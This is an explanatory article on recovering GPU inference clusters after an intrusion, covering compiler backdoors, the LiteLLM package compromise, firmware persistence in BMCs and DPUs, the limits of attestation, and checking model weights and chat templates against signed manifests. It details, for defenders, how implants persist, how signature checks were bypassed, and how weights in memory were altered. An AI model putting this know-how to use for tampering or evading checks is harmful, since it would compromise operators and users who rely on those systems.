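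Developers usually have to remove timestamps, folder names and other accidental differences to make their builds reproducible. Operators can't rebuild much of CUDA, the software layer beneath most GPU programs, because Nvidia distributes it only in compiled form. They can check those files against Nvidia's signatures or digests instead.

Suppose three build machines each have an independent 5% chance of compromise. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if all three use the same compiler, the chances are no longer independent, because one bad compiler could corrupt all three results identically.

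### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the login program, it inserts a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both additions into the new compiler.

The attacker needs to put these additions in the compiler's source code only once, and can delete them after compiling it. Anyone can then read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong, yet every compiler built with the compromised one will also be compromised. Rebuilding everything from clean source code doesn't help, and three build machines that share the compiler will all produce the same corrupted file. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely create themselves.

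David A. Wheeler answered this argument in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). His method needs the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s*, and a second compiler *T* from an unrelated origin. Let *X*(*s*) stand for the program that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The operator first checks that *A* reproduces itself, so that *A*(*s*) = *A*, and then computes

*B* = *T*(*s*) and *C* = *B*(*s*).

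*B* and *A* contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if *A* does only what *s* specifies, both carry out the same program and should give the same output for the same input. Compiling *s* with *A* produces *A*, and compiling it with *B* produces *C*, so *C* should match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's additions and *T* doesn't, *B* and *C* won't have them either, and *C* will differ from *A*.

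The method works even if *T* is slow, or malicious in some other way, as long as it doesn't tamper with *A*'s source code in a way that reproduces the same additions. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. It requires the compiler's source code and a reproducible compilation. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so a backdoor written openly in that source would pass.

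After an intrusion, most operators can simply download the compiler again on a clean machine and check the Linux distribution's signature. An intruder who arrived in May can't have altered a compiler that the distribution published in January, unless they broke into the distribution too. Diverse double-compiling becomes worth the effort when the compiler's publisher is also in doubt.

### A poisoned package in a fresh build

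Every new build downloads packages from outside, and one of them may be malicious when the build runs. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. LiteLLM is a widely used library and gateway that passes applications' requests to AI models from many providers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and cluster tokens and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the release also spread to clusters that run Kubernetes, a common control-plane program.

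The attack apparently began with Trivy, a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM, which they lead, ran Trivy in its build system without pinning the version, in an environment that also held long-lived release credentials. They believe that a compromised copy of Trivy exposed those credentials, which allowed the attackers to publish the packages. If so, Aqua Security's incomplete clean-up affected LiteLLM's users about three weeks later.

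LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would allow only about 68,000 installations of all versions, fewer than the malicious downloads alone. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000, of which the malicious downloads are 46%. PyPI estimates on this basis that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version.

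An operator who rebuilt a serving cluster during those hours could have installed the malware on every new host. LiteLLM warns that the risk extends to anyone whose other packages pulled it in as an unpinned dependency. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it pinned its dependencies. Datadog Security Labs advises treating all credentials on any host that installed the bad versions as exposed, and searching the host for persistence mechanisms, since removing the package isn't enough. An operator in the middle of a rebuild would therefore have to restart it, beginning with the identity systems.

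PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists every package with its digest. The common command "pip freeze" doesn't produce one, because it records only names and versions. PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that blocks packages published within a recent period, such as the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the LiteLLM releases. It might not have blocked the first malicious Trivy image, because Docker's exposure period lasted more than three days.

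A cooldown can also delay a security fix, which is awkward for an operator rebuilding because of an unpatched flaw. It seems sensible to exempt the fixes the rebuild needs and review those packages individually.

After the attack, LiteLLM published SHA-256 digests for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. It computed them from files it downloaded after the attack, so they can't show whether anyone had changed those files earlier. LiteLLM also compared each file's contents with the corresponding source code, which is better evidence. It has since begun signing its container images, so future users will have an earlier reference to check against.

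### What is different about GPU hosts?

GPU hosts often keep local copies of weights so that a restart doesn't require another large download. These copies may be on a separate fast disk that isn't erased when the operating system is reinstalled. A clean inference server can then load the intruder's checkpoint from the cache. Wiping the caches and downloading the weights again doesn't take long. If 300 hosts each need a 140-gigabyte model, they must download 42 terabytes in total, which takes about 56 minutes at a combined speed of 100 gigabits per second.

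Inference servers may also cache compiled GPU kernels, which are small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication and are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. An intruder who alters one can change the model's arithmetic without touching the weights or the container image. Trusted digests for these files are hard to maintain because the compiled result can depend on the GPU model and software versions. The operator should delete the files and let the server compile them again.

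A container image usually doesn't include the GPU driver. A program called a container toolkit makes the host's driver libraries available inside the container when it starts. A container whose image matches its pinned digest therefore still runs code from the host, so checking the image alone isn't enough to verify what the container executes. The toolkit can also have flaws. *GPUHammer Vulnerability*, a post by the firmware-security company Eclypsium, mentions recent ones in Nvidia's toolkit that could let a program escape from its container.

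Some Linux hosts that use secure boot compile the driver locally and sign it with a key stored on their own disk. An intruder with root access can copy that key and sign a malicious driver. Reinstalling the host removes the key from the disk but doesn't clear the mainboard's list of accepted keys, so the operator also has to delete the old key from that list.

Reinstalling the host doesn't overwrite the DPU's operating system or storage, and the new host image may arrive through the DPU. It makes sense to restore the DPU first and to check the host image's signature.

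### What reinstallation leaves behind

| Where the intruder's change is | Does reinstalling the host's operating system remove it? | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| System disk | Yes, if the installer overwrites the whole disk | Install from a clean image |
| Other local disks and caches | Often not | Wipe them |
| Firmware in the mainboard, GPU, network card or disks | No | Rewrite the firmware or replace the part |
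| BMC | No | Rewrite its firmware without relying on the BMC itself, or replace it |
| DPU | No | Reinstall its operating system and restore its firmware |
| External storage | No | Compare its contents with a trusted record |
| Control-plane settings | No, and they may restart the intruder's containers | Rebuild from reviewed settings |
| Stolen credentials | No | Revoke them and replace the keys |

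Eclypsium demonstrated the BMC problem in 2019 in research it named Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, IBM's clean-up had removed the account but left the altered firmware. An attacker could have used altered firmware to keep access to the server after it went to another customer. IBM said it would rewrite the BMC firmware before giving servers to new customers.

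Anyone who rents physical GPU servers faces the same question, because providers move them from one customer to another. Eclypsium also points to a later flaw in widely used BMC software, CVE-2024-54085, that let attackers bypass the login remotely.

Ivanti sells gateway appliances through which employees connect to company networks, and it provided an integrity checker to find altered files on them. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the checker had failed to detect compromises during several investigations because attackers had hidden traces of their intrusions. CISA also found in its laboratory that an attacker might keep root access after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that it knew of no case in which an attacker had persisted on a customer's device after the resets and updates it recommended.

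Because the checker could miss a compromise, the lack of observed cases is only modestly reassuring. A factory reset also depends on software already on the device, so it is weaker than writing a new image from outside.

Attackers had been exploiting a flaw in Barracuda Networks' email security appliances since October 2022, and the company released patches in May 2023. In June, it told customers with affected appliances to replace them immediately, whatever patches they had installed, and offered free replacements.

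Even a replacement device could be compromised. Mandiant, the security company that investigated the attacks, reported in August 2023 that the attackers had hidden one implant in the appliance's configuration database. A customer who backed up the settings and restored them on a new device could have installed the implant there too. A GPU cluster operator who buys new servers and then copies over the old control-plane settings runs the same risk.

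### When is replacing hardware the better choice?

Replacing a device is the sounder choice when the intruder could have written to its firmware and the operator has no independent way to read or rewrite it. A compromised BMC can report a successful update while keeping the old firmware. For some chips, a technician can avoid this by attaching a separate programming device to the circuit board. If that takes an hour per server, 300 servers would take 300 hours, and the labor would cost far less than new machines.

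Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $300,000 and an implant left in it would cause a $1 million loss. By the earlier rule, replacing the whole server is worthwhile only if the probability of an implant exceeds 30%. If the loss would be $100 million, perhaps because the server handles a valuable unreleased model, the threshold falls to 0.3%. Replacing all 300 servers would cost $90 million, and the operator might wait months for delivery.

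Replacing only the suspect parts is often better value. If a new BMC board and DPU cost $10,000 per server including labour, replacing them in 300 servers costs $3 million, and the threshold for a loss of $1 million per server is 1%. This works only if the intruder couldn't have altered the GPU or any other part that stays. If the BMC is soldered to the mainboard, the operator has to replace the mainboard too.

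An attacker tried and failed to reach a console server at Cloudflare's new data centre in São Paulo. According to SecurityWeek, Cloudflare sent the equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection and replaced it, although it had found no evidence of compromise. The data centre was not yet in production, so the replacement didn't interrupt any service there. In a GPU cluster in full use, the capacity lost during replacement could cost more than the parts.

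Cloud customers usually can't replace or reflash the physical machines they use. They can ask for different machines and ask how the provider restores firmware between customers. If the provider can't answer, the new machine's firmware may be no more trustworthy than the old one's.

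## How does firmware attestation work, and when does it mislead?

Replacing every server whose firmware an intruder might have altered is expensive, so most operators would rather check the firmware. The main way to do this remotely is attestation. A device computes digests of its own firmware, called measurements, signs them with a key that its manufacturer vouches for, and sends them to another machine, the verifier. The verifier compares them with reference values. If they match, the operator has good evidence that certain pieces of code were unaltered when the device started, but not that the whole machine is clean.

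### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. The mainboard's firmware runs first and loads a small program called the bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel. In a measured boot, each stage computes a digest of the next one and sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server, before handing over control. Unlike secure boot, which blocks any stage without a valid signature, measured boot only records what runs.

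The TPM keeps this record in registers that software can't set directly. Software can only extend a register, which means replacing its value according to the rule

new value = H(old value joined with measurement),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The boot registers go back to their starting value only when the server restarts.

Real digests are too long to follow by hand, so suppose that measurements are three-digit numbers and that H concatenates the old value and the measurement, then takes the remainder after division by 997. The trusted firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements 412, 873 and 256, and an intruder's altered bootloader has 874.

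| Stage measured | Trusted bootloader | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 000412 → 412 | 000412 → 412 |
| Bootloader | 412873 → 115 | 412874 → 116 |
| Kernel | 115256 → 601 | 116256 → 604 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each value depends on everything before it. The order matters too. If the server measured the kernel before the bootloader, the register would end at 364.

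An altered bootloader can report a false measurement of the kernel, because the bootloader is the program that measures it. In this example, it could report 253 instead of 256 and bring the register back to 601. With SHA-256, finding a number that restores the register would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The bootloader also can't remove its own measurement, which went into the register before the bootloader ran.

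The code that takes the first measurement is the weak point in firmware attestation, because nothing measures it before it runs. An intruder who can change that code can make it report the expected value whatever the firmware contains, and the rest of the record will look right. Manufacturers therefore put the code in memory that nobody can rewrite, or have a separate chip check it.

To check a server, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values, so an intruder can't answer with a signed record saved before the break-in. The server also sends its event log, which lists the measurements. An intruder could edit the log because it sits in ordinary memory, so the verifier recalculates each register value from the log's entries and compares the result with the signed value. If the intruder changed the bootloader's entry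 from 874 to 873, the verifier would get 601 while the signed register holds 604. If the intruder left the entry alone, the values would match, but 874 wouldn't be among the reference values.

A compromised server could still pass the nonce to a healthy server and return that server's answer. To rule this out, the operator needs a record, made before the intrusion, of which TPM key belongs to which server.

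### How a GPU reports on itself

A TPM records what the server's main processor loads, but a GPU runs firmware on small processors of its own, so it needs a separate report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, explains how the GPU produces one. NVIDIA fuses a unique device identity key into each GPU's hardware. The GPU derives another key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, so altering that firmware changes the attestation key. The GPU then uses the identity key to sign a certificate stating that the public attestation key belongs to that GPU.

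A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate authority. The verifier gets two from the GPU and three from the GPU's driver on the host. The verifier can accept certificates from a suspect host because the driver can't forge them without NVIDIA's private keys. However, the verifier needs its own trusted copy of the root's public key.

The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for establishing a device's identity and what firmware it reports. For its network devices, NVIDIA (2025) lists eight SPDM commands, including commands to fetch certificates, check that the device holds its private key, and request measurements. These network devices use the hash function SHA-384. To attest a GPU, the verifier generates a nonce, the driver passes it to the GPU, and the GPU returns signed measurements.

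The verifier then compares the measurements with known correct values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes an online service that supplies these values for each firmware release in signed lists called reference integrity manifests. The verifier needs two manifests for a GPU, one for the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card) and one for what NVIDIA calls the driver.

The name of NVIDIA's "Driver" measurements is misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that a GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures its fuses, its VBIOS and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but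 the developer's experiment supports it.

The GPU's report doesn't cover the driver, which handles the weights on their way into the GPU. A responder who relies on that report alone could approve a server with a malicious driver. To cover the driver, the operator has to include it in the host's own measurements. Linux can add digests of the files it loads to the TPM's record, and it can reject disk blocks that don't match a trusted digest.

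An operator can have the comparison done by NVIDIA's remote service or by a local verifier. The remote service runs in a protected, attested part of a cloud machine, where it checks the evidence and returns a signed result. The local verifier runs on the customer's side but still depends on the manufacturer, because it fetches manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. After an intrusion, the responder can collect the evidence on the suspect server but should check it on a clean machine, using a nonce generated there. If the check ran on the suspect server, a compromised kernel could falsify the result.

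The attestation result contains more than a pass or a fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate fields for whether the nonce matched, whether each certificate was valid, expired or revoked, whether the verifier could fetch the manifests and verify their signatures, and whether the measurements agreed. Another field records whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on, which an operator who read only the measurement result would miss.

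### What can be attested besides the GPU?

Many components of a recent NVIDIA system can be attested. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in the BlueField-3 DPU, the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, and the NVLink 6 switch chip. For the switch trays that connect the GPUs in a GB200 rack, NVIDIA also documents attestation of the BMC, the tray's own processor firmware and the NVSwitch chips.

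| Component | What its report covers | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Fuses, VBIOS and firmware loaded by the driver | The driver itself |
| BMC on a GB200 switch tray | The stored BMC image | Whatever lies outside the image, normally including user accounts |
| BlueField-3 DPU | Hardware configuration and firmware | Programs that someone installs on the DPU later |
| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards | Firmware | Changes in the card's memory after start-up |
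| NVSwitch chips on a GB200 switch tray | The stored firmware image | The routing tables written to the chips later |
| Host with a TPM | Firmware, settings and bootloaders | Later programs, unless the operating system measures them |

Many older servers have a BMC but no separate chip to measure it, and an operator can't add one with a software update.

On the GB200 switch tray, each main component has a separate root-of-trust chip that measures the two flash chips holding the component's firmware. The BMC collects the measurement reports and passes them to the outside verifier. A compromised BMC could withhold a report, but it couldn't forge one, because only the root-of-trust chips have the signing keys. It might still be able to replay an old report, because NVIDIA's command-line tool makes the nonce optional and the BMC generates one if the caller omits it. A responder who suspects the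 BMC should always supply the nonce.

BlueField-3 uses DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a scheme for chips that have no TPM. A DICE device contains a secret that only its first boot code can read. In simplified form, the boot code computes

layer secret = H(device secret joined with digest of the next firmware),

passes the layer secret to that firmware, and locks the device secret away until the next restart. The firmware derives its keys from the layer secret. If an intruder changes one byte of the firmware, its digest changes and so do the keys, and the altered firmware can't work out the keys that the genuine version would have had. DICE thus makes the key itself evidence of the code that holds it. On NVIDIA's DPU, the boot code creates two further certificates at each start. One contains a digest of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the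 other a digest of the runtime firmware.

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began developing together. Chip makers can build it into processors, GPUs and other data-centre devices, and it uses DICE to identify those devices. Every later check depends on the root of trust. Outsiders can examine Caliptra's design, whereas with a proprietary root of trust they mostly have to trust the manufacturer. They still can't easily confirm that a finished chip follows the published design, and Caliptra doesn't help with chips already installed.

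Attestation can also leave gaps between devices, even when each device can attest to itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a customer verifying "the whole arrangement" through a report on the virtual machine and one from the GPU. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds that on B300 servers, where several customers can share the switches between GPUs, a customer can't yet attest the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the switches' routing tables. These determine which GPUs can communicate. The servers' owner can inspect these components by other means, but a customer who rents part of a server has to trust the provider.

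### Protection, detection and recovery

Attestation can reveal that firmware has changed, but it can't keep an intruder out or repair the damage. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST Special Publication 800-193) covers all three tasks, under the names detection, protection and recovery, in both the public draft (Regenscheid, 2017) and the final version (2018).

Protection means that a device accepts only updates with a valid signature, and that nobody can write to its firmware by another route. The device should also refuse unauthorised rollbacks to older versions with known weaknesses. For detection, a root of trust checks the firmware before the device runs it, and this check must keep working even if an attack on the firmware succeeds. Recovery restores a genuine version, for example from a backup in separate storage. Where practical, the device should keep a copy of the altered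 firmware as evidence for responders.

The guide grades whole machines as well as devices. In a Protected machine, every critical device resists unauthorised changes but may be unable to repair itself. In a Recoverable machine, every critical device can detect corruption and restore itself. A Resilient machine meets all the guidelines. Because every critical device must qualify, one weak network controller keeps the whole server out of the grade. Responders can apply the scheme by asking the manufacturer which devices can recover without help. The others will need rewriting from outside or replacing.

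Rewriting firmware from outside the device avoids relying on the device's own update program. Regenscheid requires that software on the main processor be unable to interfere with a root of trust. He also allows a secure local update, which requires someone to be physically present. A remote console doesn't count as physical presence, and neither does any signal that malware on the machine could fake.

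With the server off, a technician uses a programming device to read the firmware chip and keeps the copy as evidence. The technician then writes the manufacturer's image to the chip and reads it again to confirm the result. The digest of the whole chip usually won't match the manufacturer's, because parts of the chip hold serial numbers, network addresses and settings, but the code regions should match exactly. The technician also needs to reset the settings to their defaults, because an intruder can use them to weaken a machine without changing any code. Where a device has two firmware chips, as on the GB200 switch tray, the technician has to rewrite both, or the server may later fall back to the intruder's copy.

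Another controller can sometimes reimage a device. The BMC on a BlueField card can store what NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* calls a golden image and write it to the DPU's main processor. This bypasses the DPU's own software and is convenient for a fleet of hundreds. But the command that makes the golden image copies whatever the DPU is currently running, so if someone ran it during the compromise window, the image may contain the implant. The method also depends on the card's BMC, which the intruder may have reached too.

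### Genuine firmware with known flaws

Attestation checks that a device matches its manufacturer's record, but manufacturers often publish flawed firmware, so a device running flawed firmware can pass. NVIDIA's verifier checks a GPU against the manifest for the version the GPU reports, so a GPU running an old release passes. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, recorded that in April 2025 NVIDIA's manifest service still listed driver release 535.104.05, although the 550 series was already out.

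An intruder can install an old signed version of the firmware and then attack its known flaw. The remedy is for the verifier to enforce a minimum version for every device, separately from comparing measurements. It also helps if the device refuses downgrades. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026), an article that promotes Eclypsium, NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier in its Secure AI mode.

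The BMC login bypass CVE-2024-54085 shows that a matching measurement may mean little. It affects MegaRAC, BMC software that the firmware company AMI sells to many server makers. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and on 25 June CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Cyber Security News repeats a report that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

An intruder who enters this way doesn't need to change the firmware. They could create an administrator account, mount a remote disk and restart the server from it. The stored BMC image would still match its reference value. The operator has to install the fixed firmware, reset the BMC's settings and accounts, replace its credentials, and move its interface to an isolated network.

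Secure boot has the same problem with genuine software. Binarly (2026), another firmware-security company, describes CVE-2025-3052, a flaw in a start-up module validly signed under a Microsoft certificate. Any machine that trusts the certificate will run the module, and an attacker can use the flaw to bypass secure boot. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosures, the attacker must first be able to change a particular firmware setting, but could then install malware that remains after the operating system is reinstalled.

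Microsoft responded by adding 14 digests to the list of software that secure boot must reject, but servers are unprotected until they receive the new list. Measured boot can help in the meantime because it records the module's digest in the event log. A verifier that checks the log against a list of permitted digests would detect an unexpected module, but one that only checks whether secure boot is on would accept the machine.

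### Changes after the measurement

Most measurements describe the code a device loaded when it started. If an intruder exploits a kernel flaw an hour later, the TPM's boot registers keep the same values and the server still passes attestation. A fresh nonce proves that the signature is new, but the signed measurements may be weeks old.

A DPU can make this worse because it may be able to read and write the host's memory without involving the main processor. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which carries a CNN report from October 2026, says Eclypsium used such access to change a model's weights in memory, although certain security settings had to be off. NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections can block this attack.

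The best remedy is to take a new measurement. The responder can cut the server's power, start it from a clean image, and attest it before it joins the network or receives any secrets. Cutting the power is better than an ordinary restart, which may leave some devices running with their old memory. Afterwards the operating system can keep measuring the programs it loads, but the responder can't rely on it to report a compromise of its own kernel.

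### Missing reference values

To check a signed measurement, a verifier needs a reference value to compare it with. The list the IETF recorded in April 2025 contained manifests for GPU drivers, GPU VBIOS, network card firmware and switch firmware, but a server's disks, power controllers and other parts also have firmware. NVIDIA's documentation for BlueField-3 separates measurements that have a reference value in its manifest from those that don't. A device can therefore return a complete signed report that the verifier can only partly check.

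An operator who measured every device on arrival can use those values instead, if the intruder could not have changed them. Without those values, comparing machines of the same model can help. Suppose 300 identical servers should have the same disk firmware, but 299 report one digest and the last reports another. That difference needs an explanation. The comparison would not detect an intruder who altered all 300 in the same way.

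Some companies sell reference data. Eclypsium's sales brochure, *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), advertises a database of over 15 million firmware hashes, but even a large database may lack the release an operator needs. The operator should ask for a match on the exact component before paying.

### Broken signature checks

Firmware protection depends on a device rejecting code without a valid signature, and programmers sometimes implement that check incorrectly. On NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs, each boot stage is supposed to verify the next, starting from unchangeable code and a key digest in the chip's fuses. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a 2026 conference talk by Lyakhov and Michael, demonstrated a way around secure boot on BlueField-3. They used it to build the first known DPU bootkit, which is malware that starts before the operating system, and then attacked the host's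 memory from the card.

Attestation can still detect a bootkit that the signature check fails to block, because it relies on measurements of what actually ran. If an intact root of trust measures the boot stage that the bootkit changes, the digest will differ from the expected value and the verifier will detect the change. If the measurements don't cover that stage, the DPU can still pass. After a DPU compromise, the responder therefore needs to know exactly which boot stages the report covers, and should rewrite the DPU's software from outside the DPU if this is unclear.

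In September 2025, Supermicro, a large maker of GPU servers, published fixes for two flaws in how its BMCs check new firmware, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could install an altered image that passed the signature check. The checking program took the list of regions to verify from the image itself, so the attacker had some control over what it verified. One of the flaws let attackers bypass a fix Supermicro had issued earlier that year.

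A responder therefore can't assume that a BMC's firmware is genuine just because the BMC accepts only signed updates. Installing the fix through the suspect BMC doesn't prove that the firmware is genuine either.

In early 2025, Google's security researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode, a layer of instructions inside a processor that determines how it carries out some operations. AMD signs its microcode updates, but the signature check relied on a function that is secure only if its key stays secret, and AMD had used an example key from a public NIST document. Someone with administrator rights on the host could therefore load their own microcode on several generations of AMD processors.

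Forged microcode could undermine the protection of confidential virtual machines and some measurements of the host's software. It disappears when the power goes off, so the intruder has to reload it after each restart. AMD issued updates, and its attestation reports let a customer check that the processor has the fix. The operator should require the corrected version before accepting the rest of the report.

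### When the attestation key leaks

An intruder with the device's private key can sign any measurements they like. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas that Intel and AMD processors provide for sensitive programs. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they recorded the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines.

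The researchers also showed that the keys could undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, where the customer relies on reports from both the processor and the GPU. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope for their designs.

An intruder who came in over the network can't attach recording equipment to the operator's server, but they can take a key from a server they bought and use it to sign reports about the operator's machine. This works if the verifier accepts any key with a valid manufacturer's certificate. Operators can prevent it by accepting only keys they recorded from their own hardware and checking whether the manufacturer has revoked them. Customers of a cloud provider have less protection, because the provider's staff have physical access to the machines whose keys are accepted.

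TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher restored disabled memory on an NVIDIA chip by disturbing its power supply during start-up and writing to fuses that the company had locked. Her work weakens the claim that nobody can alter a value once it is in a fuse, though it doesn't show that anyone can read a GPU's identity key. On GPUs that include their fuses in the measurements, such a change might still show up in the report.

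### What to conclude from a pass, a mismatch or no answer

A pass supports a narrow claim about the measured firmware, and its value for the whole machine depends on how much of the machine the reports cover. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the intruder left a firmware implant in a server, that the implant could equally well be in any of 20 components, and that attestation covers 12 of them without ever missing a change. The chance of detection is 12/20, or 60%. By the earlier formula for a search that finds nothing, a pass leaves a probability of

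0.1 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 4.3%.

Even this assumes that the intruder picked a component at random. Someone who had read the manufacturer's documentation would pick one of the eight that the reports don't cover, and the probability would stay at 10%. The responder should focus on rewriting or replacing whichever of those eight the intruder had the access to change.

A mismatch means the device's firmware differs from the reference, which can have a harmless cause. Suppose three of 300 servers have an implant that attestation always detects, and 5% of the clean servers fail because someone installed a release that isn't on the operator's list. About 15 clean servers and three compromised ones will fail, so a failing server has roughly a one in six chance of being compromised, which is much too high to ignore but far from proof.

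The details of a failed check usually help to distinguish a legitimate firmware change from tampering. One version of NVIDIA's remote verifier returns the measurements that failed, along with the expected values. If the device's value matches another genuine release, and reliable records show that an administrator installed that release before the compromise window, the responder can treat the mismatch as legitimate and update the device. Otherwise, they should take the server off the network, copy the firmware for the investigators, and only then rewrite it from outside the device or replace the part.

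A missing attestation result is harder to interpret than a mismatch. If the device has never supported attestation, the missing result isn't evidence either way. Sometimes the verifier couldn't reach the manufacturer's manifest service, and retrying will resolve the problem. But if a device used to produce reports and has stopped, the responder should treat that as a mismatch. An intruder who can't forge a signature may still be able to block the report, which is enough to get a compromised machine back into service if the operator accepts machines that don't report.

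## How can stored weights be shown to be unaltered?

Firmware attestation covers the code inside a server's devices but not the model files in the weight store. To check those, the operator needs a manifest (a list of the model's files with the digest of each) made before the compromise window. A trusted machine recomputes the digest of every file in the store and compares it with the manifest. If they all match and the manifest is genuine, the stored model is bit-for-bit the same as when the manifest was made. This check takes little effort. The harder parts are showing that the manifest is genuine and dealing with files that never had one.

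### Reading the weight store

The operator starts with a newly installed machine that the intruder never had access to. The operator also needs to check the program that compares the digests, since it usually comes from PyPI, the public package repository that attackers used to spread the malicious LiteLLM releases. NVIDIA recommends comparing the downloaded program with an expected SHA-256 digest before using it.

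The operator then checks the signature on the manifest with a public key obtained from outside the weight store. They also need evidence that the signature was made before the compromise window. A date inside the manifest isn't enough, because anyone who holds the signing key can write any date there.

Next, the machine reads the files as plain bytes, without loading the model. That makes it safe to check files in Pickle, an older format that can run code when a program loads it. The comparison should flag missing and added files as well as changed ones. Some loading programs choose between files by name, so they could load a file the intruder added instead of one that passed the check.

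Like a compromised kernel, a compromised store could send different bytes to the checking machine and the inference servers. It is therefore safer to copy each file to new storage during the check, compute the digest from the copy, and have the inference servers load weights only from the new storage. Banerjee and Aarne consider the most promising defence against a model swap to be checksums of the weights, together with signed checkpoints and provenance checks at each stage of development.

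### What the manifest has to list

Several small files can change a model's answers as much as the large weight files can, so hashing only the weight files is not enough.

| File | What it does | What a change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers that the model reads, and back | The words that reach the model or the user |
| Chat template | Arranges standing instructions and messages into one text | The instructions in every conversation |
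| Configuration | Sets the model's dimensions and options | How the server uses the weights |
| Index | Lists which weights are in which file | Which numbers the server loads |
| Adapter | Adjusts the weights | The model's behaviour |
| Code supplied with the model | Defines parts that the inference server doesn't already know | Anything the inference server has permission to do |

A chat template might take up 4 kilobytes of a 1-terabyte model, so including it in a manifest adds almost no work. Adapters are easier to forget because they are often stored separately from the base model. One server may load dozens of them for different customers, and each needs a manifest entry.

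Files that can run code should have stricter controls than a digest comparison. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives a ban on Pickle files as an example of a rule an organisation could enforce in addition to checking signatures.

### How long does it take?

A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A processor core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes, to hash it. That speed is an assumption, reasonable for recent processors with built-in SHA-256 instructions. Older processors may take several times as long.

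A developer may have hundreds of checkpoints. Reading 500 of this size at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 14 hours, and five cores can hash the data at that rate. The reading speed is also an assumption, and it matters more than the hashing speed because adding cores is easier than speeding up a shared store. At 1 gigabyte a second, the same job takes almost six days. Users don't have to wait for all of it, because the operator can start with the checkpoint that production needs, which takes 100 seconds to read at 10 gigabytes a second.

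SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, so several cores can't share the work of computing one digest. They can hash separate pieces at the same time, and developers usually split large models into several files, called shards. A Merkle tree combines the pieces' digests by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until only one value, the root, is left.

Take a model with four shards and the toy hash function from the measured-boot example, which joins two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 997.

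| | In the manifest | In the store now |
|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 214 | 214 |
| Shard 2 | 530 | 530 |
| Shard 3 | 377 | 378 |
| Shard 4 | 861 | 861 |
| Shards 1 and 2 | 214530 → 175 | 214530 → 175 |
| Shards 3 and 4 | 377861 → 995 | 378861 → 1 |
| Root | 175995 → 523 | 175001 → 526 |

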